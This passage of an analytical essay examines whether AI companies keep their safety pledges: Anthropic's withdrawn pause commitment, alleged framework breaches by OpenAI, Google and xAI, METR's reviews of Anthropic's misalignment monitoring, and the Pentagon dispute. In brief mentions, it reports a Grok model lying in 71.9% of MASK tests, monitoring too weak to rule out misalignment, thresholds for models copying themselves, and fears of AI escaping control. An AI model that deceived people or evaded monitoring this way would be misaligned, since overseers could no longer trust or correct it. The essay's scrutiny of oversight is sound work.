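The Index's one finding directly about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some added an escape clause that makes the commitment depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The four companies had also gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models.

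A company that rewrites a promise before it requires anything has not technically broken it, but the result is much the same for people who were relying on it. A company can still act on a weakened commitment, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of Astra's development in August 2026, two months after the Index stopped collecting evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for a wide release.

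The reviewers also looked at who could stop a dangerous release, which affects how reliable a company's commitments are, whatever its motives. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some merit, because anyone can test a model with public weights without the company's permission, which makes some of the company's claims easier to check.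 But a company can't recall published weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. The objection also doesn't explain why Mistral still hadn't published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

Other criticism concerns the panel. Axios pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that reviewers such as Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj share significant concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. She might be fair to OpenAI, but in most fields a reviewer in her position would not grade the company. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any reviewer was unusually harsh.

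The panel's views probably affect how high the grades are more than the order of the companies. A reviewer who believes nobody knows how to control very powerful AI will give every company a low grade for existential safety. A more relaxed panel might have given Anthropic a B, but it would probably still have ranked Anthropic above xAI. Wang and colleagues used different criteria and also had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, although both assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, so companies score well on both for the same habits. The four companies that ignored the institute's survey finished in the bottom four places.

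The Index's scores also don't certify how safely individual models perform, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), though customers could read them that way.

### Three alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, takes a narrower approach, comparing particular releases with the company's own framework. Gallagher describes three cases where it found a mismatch.

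In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The watchdog argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

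OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it makes the promise much weaker. The company also said it had no robust way to test for this ability, so the safeguards might never take effect.

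On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked where those evaluations were.

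A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the watchdog asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, and that these had found Deep Think safe enough to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published separate safety documentation for it. The watchdog suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

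The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the jump somewhat, since the previous version of Deep Think had already scored 45.1%. A rise from there to 84.6% is still material in any ordinary sense of the word. Google may have kept its promise to test and failed only to publish the results in time, if it did run the extra evaluations. But if Deep Think was running on the new model, the spokesperson's first answer was false, which would be worse than publishing late.

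xAI is the simplest case because its framework contained a number. The company published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time.

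xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger worry with coding models, which often act on a computer without supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it only makes sense as a rate of dishonesty.) The company may have improved the model until it just passed, or the result may be luck. Either way, a limit that allows a model to lie in 49% of such tests is very lenient, and xAI had chosen it for itself.

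These cases show that frameworks can fail to constrain companies even when nobody has rewritten them. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because watchdogs look for breaches and have little reason to write about releases that followed the rules. They are also poor evidence about motives, since people at OpenAI may honestly have read the company's wording differently from its critics. But in all three cases the company chose the reading that allowed it to release the model, which is what we would expect if competition influences how companies interpret their promises.

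### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders see more than the Midas Project could. In August 2026, it published a 186-page report on its models' risks. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Companies that care only about appearances don't usually volunteer such problems.

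In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

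If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion was correct in August 2026 but could become wrong as its models improve, and the company might not notice.

METR has reached similar verdicts on the parts of Anthropic's reports about AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from such AI was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

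Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that in November the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason if the company fears a race, though it is also convenient if the company wants to keep its lead.

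The arrangement has since become closer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team since October, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

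Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one, and that suggesting otherwise looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR has too few staff. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to hand the audit to someone else.

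Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Publishing is still useful. Unlike Binance's monitors, who report in confidence, METR has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was weaker than the company suggested. This is some evidence that METR's social ties haven't silenced it. But its access depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep hearing criticism.

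### What verification would take

The three alleged breaches needed different remedies. An auditor with access to Google's systems could have quickly found out which model Deep Think ran on. OpenAI's dispute was about the meaning of a sentence, so access alone would not have helped. Somebody needed the authority to interpret the framework before the release. xAI's test result was clear, but nobody outside the company could stop the release.

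Clearer promises would make these audits easier. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what would count as evidence of meeting it, and that governments adapt commitments to what each company does. They also suggest that companies publish a progress report, for instance six months after signing, explaining what they changed because of the pledge. Anthropic already has a web page listing the steps it has taken on each of its commitments. Such a page is still a self-assessment, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

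The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, is trying to build a profession of outside auditors. But auditors need a standard to audit against. Gallagher points out that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its Frontier Compliance Framework because that document requires so little. Environmental certification has the same weakness.

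For that reason, Gallagher wants an independent board to write the standards. It also matters who would pay and appoint the board's members. Most of the people who best understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them.

Hadfield and Clark have proposed a market of licensed private regulators. Every AI company would have to hire one to write its technical rules and inspect the company. The government would set targets, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed them. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their rules faster, and they would compete to find cheaper ways of making AI safe.

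Private regulators might also compete to be lenient, since the companies would choose which one to hire. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess the investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the threat of losing their licences is supposed to keep regulators strict, but this works only if the government can tell good regulators from bad ones. In aviation, it could count accidents. An AI catastrophe may not be preceded by smaller accidents, so the government would have to judge regulators by tests and risk assessments. METR found that even Anthropic's tests and risk assessments were not good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

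## Anthropic's dropped pause commitment as a test case

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. The company had a stronger reputation for caution than its rivals, and its leaders thought the promise might become extremely expensive within two years. The withdrawal is the closest we have to a natural experiment on whether an AI company keeps its safety promises under competition.

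### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", which would not have covered an ordinary competitor moving quickly. Williams and Freund, who analysed the policy for the research centre GovAI, quote its example of "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence.

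Version 2, published in October 2024, had a much wider exception, which no longer required a rival to be a bad actor. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards of its own. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many people continued to think the pause was unconditional.

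Anthropic relaxed other rules at the same time, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A model's ability to copy itself and act without human help no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards, because the company had decided that the level of ability it originally set as the threshold did not require them. The company also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

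Escape clauses were part of the idea for these policies from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, had helped METR develop that idea in 2023. METR suggested then that a company using such a clause should tell its staff, board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its work was no longer safe, so that the clause would also serve as a warning. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it ever had to use the clause.

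### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
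| Safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | Level 3 protections, in place since May 2025 | The same protections, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation to make a "strong argument", at a much higher threshold |
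| Public reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which the company calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". A Risk Report must have an outside review only if a model could compress two years of AI progress into one and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public version. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, though it has invited METR to review its reports without waiting for them to be met.

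Anthropic kept part of its pause commitment. In an appendix, it still promises to delay a model of that power if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk of catastrophe. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar expense, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

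The appendix contains no promise to delay in the situation that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Karnofsky wrote of the appendix that "both the downsides and upsides of this content are pretty low", because a company can rarely know how safe its rivals' models are.

Anthropic also reversed a principle from 2023, when it refused to count other companies' models as part of the existing danger in measuring how much its own model added. It can now justify going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' systems pose the risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must describe what it did to raise the alarm and encourage regulation.

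### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone would make the world less safe. If one company stopped to build better safeguards and the others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Travis Kalanick gave much the same reason in 2013 when Uber followed Lyft into unlicensed rides. Teams in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues also cut safety under this pressure.

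An obvious reply is that governments could not ignore a pause. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal and might have moved others to act, whereas a report admitting to unacceptable risk would not get the same reaction. Karnofsky thinks a pause would instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the current political climate, and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire people.

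His reason is that a company may go through a long period when it can't show that its model is either safe or dangerous. Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work at the beginning of such a period would have little evidence to show a sceptical government.

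The strength of the argument depends on how much of its lead a company would lose. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggested for illustration that things might go well 80% of the time if a careful company builds the most powerful AI quickly and 60% of the time if someone else does. If the careful company has a 40% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 68%.

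Suppose a pause would raise the chance of a good outcome if the company finishes first from 80% to 90%. If a short pause cuts the company's chance of finishing first from 40% to 35%, the overall chance of a good outcome rises to about 71%. If a long pause cuts it to 10%, the overall chance falls to 63%. A pause is worthwhile if the company keeps at least two-thirds of its original chance of finishing first.

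The old policy might have required a very long pause. Karnofsky thought the next safety level would require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic could do this in time only by stopping development, potentially for years, or by doing something with a similar effect. On these numbers, he is probably right that such a pause would do more harm than good. But that is not a reason to reject a promise to delay for, say, up to three months, and Anthropic did not replace its open-ended promise with a limited one.

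The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. If they too would have an 80% chance of a good outcome, then a pause can only help, however far behind Anthropic falls. Every company in a race has a reason to believe that it is the careful one. A critic of the rewrite argued that a company that responds to reckless competitors by moving as fast as they do may no longer deserve to be called cautious.

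Companies could also pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of safety tests, its developer should stop certain work and other developers should be told and stop related work too, until they have adequate precautions in place. Karnofsky doesn't think this is realistic, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

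Anthropic's other argument is that the old rule distorted its risk assessments. If its staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. This created the pressure that Karnofsky described. The problem is real, but Anthropic could have addressed it without removing the penalty, by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new appendix also preserves a weaker form of the same incentive, since Anthropic can avoid its remaining duty to delay by concluding that a competitor is close behind.

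Karnofsky also argued that people work harder towards goals they can reach. He credited the old policy with getting many teams to cooperate on making Claude refuse dangerous requests about weapons, which was difficult but possible. The later security goals were so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or hope the deadline never came. He compared this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. If he is right, Anthropic may do more safety work under the Roadmap than it did under the stricter policy, even though outsiders have less assurance that it would ever pause development.

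### Objections, and Karnofsky's replies

Many critics were angrier about how Anthropic had presented the old policy than about the new one. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Karnofsky accepted that this impression had been easy to get and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and that the policy's escape clauses had been public.

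Another critic quoted an earlier report in which Karnofsky had described commitments to delay AI development if safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky replied that the report also discussed escape clauses, and that he had always hoped such policies would lead to regulation rather than voluntary pauses. His own record seems fairly consistent, but that is little help to people who relied on what his colleagues told them. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

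Some critics said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky guessed this was partly true but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for examples, but people who joined Anthropic because of its policy may not want to say so in public, particularly if they still work there.

Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, but version 2.2, which Anthropic published that May, still contained the promise. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was misleading anyone, because one senior adviser's opinion isn't a company decision. But people who joined the company that summer might have liked to know that the adviser working on the promise full-time wanted to remove it.

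Critics also complained that the debate had ignored money. Anthropic's leaders owned large stakes in the company, and Karnofsky is married to one of them, its president, Daniela Amodei. In November 2026 the company sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026). If a pause reduced that value by just 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion, or 15,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to the leaders' assurances about why they accepted the case against pausing unilaterally. Their financial interest doesn't make that case wrong, and it has also persuaded people with no shares.

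Williams and Freund raised the most difficult objection for Anthropic, which is that its own reasoning should make it push harder for strict laws. Karnofsky agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies", though one reader wished that sentence had not come two-thirds of the way through a very long post. Karnofsky said he was sad that politicians had so little interest in strict rules, and he expected governments to require mainly what companies were already doing. Some readers answered that Anthropic had helped create this political climate, because Dario Amodei had spoken against pausing AI. Lawfare quotes Amodei advising governments to "intervene as surgically as possible".

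The political situation was less bleak in the EU than Karnofsky implied. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic signed, already bars companies from going ahead with a model unless they find its risks acceptable. So on paper, a version of Anthropic's old promise still applies in Europe, but Anthropic itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They warmed to it after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little to the danger. They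 preferred an open admission that it would not pause. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap's goals, and noted that it would mostly be "grading its own homework".

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI had dealt with the same problem ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would do so only after confirming that the risks in the world had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

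These conditions are stricter in some ways than Anthropic's 2024 clause, under which a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause applies after a release, which outsiders can see. OpenAI's default is still to hold a dangerous model back, so it has to give a reason for going ahead, whereas under version 3.0 of its policy Anthropic usually goes ahead and explains itself in a report.

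But a clause like OpenAI's allows standards to fall in small steps. If each company may drop to slightly above the least careful one, the next company to use the clause starts from a lower point. OpenAI also decides itself whether the clause's conditions are met. It did not use the clause when it paused part of Astra's development in August 2026. This is mildly encouraging, though no rival's release had yet given it a strong reason to use it.

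Anthropic's rewrite was part of a wider retreat from pause commitments. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned theirs. OpenAI moved first, so Anthropic didn't start the trend, but it may have made it easier for others to follow.

### From version 3.0 to the November delay

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July. The July version keeps the structure of 3.0, including the appendix on competitors. Four revisions in less than five months are a lot for a document that outsiders are supposed to rely on, although frequent small corrections may be better than one large reversal.

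Some early evidence suggests that the Roadmap works as Karnofsky hoped. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one goal in October, almost three months early. It had promised to develop an internal method of finding ways around Claude's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it had said in advance that it had "moderate confidence" of reaching this goal. Outsiders would learn more about how seriously it takes the Roadmap if it missed a goal.

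Meanwhile the company began to speak more favourably about slowing down. In June it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei and several other founders signed.

None of this satisfied Anthropic's critics. On 18 November, just before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic used its safety branding to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe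 AI company".

"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite. Anthropic officials told TIME about it themselves, as Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) records, and Karnofsky defended it at length the same day. The word fits the 2024 footnote better. The rest of the charge is harder to dismiss, because the company's reputation for safety helped it recruit, as Amodei himself says.

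The list of signatories is impressive but difficult to interpret. It includes the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It also includes Nate Soares, whose institute warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI progress under the name Beff Jezos. People who think Anthropic is reckless and people who think it spreads fear to win regulation can both sign a sentence like this. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also have ties to competitors. So the statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of many different people, but much weaker evidence about its motives.

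The closest thing to a response came twelve days later, when Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said that if he ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". This is a kind of new pause commitment, though it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

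The delay fits poorly with Kaplan's remark that stopping would not help anyone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic evidently thinks it can sometimes slow down alone without falling too far behind, which makes it more puzzling that it has not promised to do so again. Karnofsky had written in February that pausing alone might be right in some circumstances, but that he couldn't define them well enough to make a commitment. He said he had a private document describing them, but outsiders can't rely on that.

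It is hard to tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the valuation from its share sale, that is roughly $100 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, but if investors reward short delays, a cynical company would delay too.

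Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. As in version 3.0, the company takes a modest step alone and recommends a larger one for everybody.

His essay answers part of the complaint that Anthropic should push harder for legislation. He called for compulsory testing, outside evaluators inside companies and limits on self-improving AI, and he opposed broad federal limits on state laws. But a month earlier, a leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill had contained so many limits on state laws that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), did not think it was clearly better than no bill at all. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. He would pause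 AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

### Which explanation fits best

Of the four explanations, the episode best supports the one in which concern about safety is real but yields to competition. Kaplan came close to saying this in his interview, and the appendix on competitors makes it policy. Anthropic will delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful too. The company also asked for rules that would bind everyone, as this explanation predicts, although it was slow to ask for strict ones.

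Commercial advantage explains much of the same behaviour. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the ones that would have been most expensive. A company preparing to sell shares also has an obvious reason to drop a promise that might force it to stop developing its main product. But a purely cynical company could have kept the pledge as free advertising until a model reached the threshold, then used the escape clause. Anthropic instead dropped the pledge early and in public, which lost it trust sooner than necessary.

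The earlier Bayes example used guesses that 60% of sincere firms and 90% of commercial ones would drop a pledge under competition. Suppose that half of the sincere firms that dropped a pledge would do it early and openly, but only a quarter of the commercial ones would. The chance that the company is sincere then rises from 50% to 57%. With less generous guesses about how a sincere firm behaves, it would fall below 50%. Anthropic's rewrite of its commitment shouldn't change anyone's opinion of its sincerity very much in either direction.

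A company that has given in to competition is even harder to distinguish from one that has correctly concluded that pausing alone is harmful, because both would have rewritten the policy. They should behave differently when a pause is short enough to preserve most of the company's lead, because a sincere company would then pause. The six-week delay, if it was real, therefore counts in Anthropic's favour, although the company has not promised to do the same again, which counts against it.

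In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively. A company that is sure the world is safer with it in the lead will treat almost anything that keeps it there as a safety measure. Its leaders would then make the same decisions out of sincerity as out of ambition, and they may be unable to tell which is motivating them.

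As for divided motives, Karnofsky described a long and laborious process in which people at Anthropic had a fair amount of discussion about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. Such disagreement is normal in large organisations and doesn't show that anyone was insincere.

The evidence about reliability is much clearer. Anthropic dropped its promise after 29 months, before it had ever forced the company to stop. Board approval and consultation with the trust probably slowed the change but did not prevent it. One case can't show how often AI companies abandon expensive promises, or what a lone pause would have achieved, because nobody tried one. But it does show that a company can seem sincere, have unusual internal checks, and still drop such a promise. If Anthropic was the company most likely to keep it, outsiders should expect less from the others, unless a law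 or a large lead over competitors makes the promise easier to keep.

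## What AI companies gave up for safety, and what insiders report

Two days after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, it refused a demand from the Pentagon, and the next day it lost the US government as a customer. Within a week, the company had given up one expensive promise and kept another. Outsiders can learn more from choices like these than from a published framework, if a company interested only in profit would have chosen differently.

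### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. When the talks failed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work.

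The contract was worth only about 1% of a year's revenue at the time. The label put much more revenue at risk, because many of Anthropic's customers also work for the Pentagon. In March the company's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though as the plaintiff, the company had a reason to give a high figure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and lead customers to delay purchases.

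Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and the company probably avoided losing researchers who would have hated the Pentagon's terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than three times its rate early in the year. But Anthropic couldn't have known this in February. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity because of what the company expected to lose. At the time, the Pentagon was also threatening to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to cooperate.

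A company that cared only about profit could have taken the easier option that OpenAI took within hours, which was to sign an agreement allowing all lawful uses and tell the public that it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman later said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI tightened the wording. If the earlier guesses about keeping a pledge under competition are right, Anthropic's refusal raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 80%. Few other acts by an AI company would justify such a large change.

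However, the refusal is evidence of only a narrow kind of concern. Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable to control them. Losing the Pentagon's business didn't slow development of Anthropic's next model, whereas a pause would have. This may be why the company could keep one promise and drop the other in the same week. It also fits the explanation that companies' concern is real until acting on it threatens their place in the race.

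The Pentagon used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company challenged the government in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label issued under the other law by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view.

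On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood then. If it survives, every AI company will lose more by keeping limits of this kind, so fewer will keep them, and keeping one will be stronger evidence of sincerity.

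### Holding back Claude and Mythos

Anthropic's best-known earlier sacrifice is its decision not to release Claude first. In the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, according to Perrigo's TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In February 2026, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said he had feared starting an arms race (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

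It was expensive in hindsight. By one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and most people now think of it as the original chatbot. But that success surprised even OpenAI, so Amodei probably expected to give up much less. Anthropic might also have struggled to serve millions of users. One of its largest investors was Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, which collapsed three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

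On the other hand, a company that delays a product for the sake of its reputation would want people to know. Anthropic told few outsiders about Claude in 2022, so it earned little credit for restraint while it waited, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. But the restraint ended within four months of a competitor's launch. It may not have delayed the race, since people at OpenAI could have heard about Claude and hurried to release something of their own.

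The restricted release of the Mythos models in 2026 is weaker evidence. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted more organisations in June and forecast that rivals would match Mythos. By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2.

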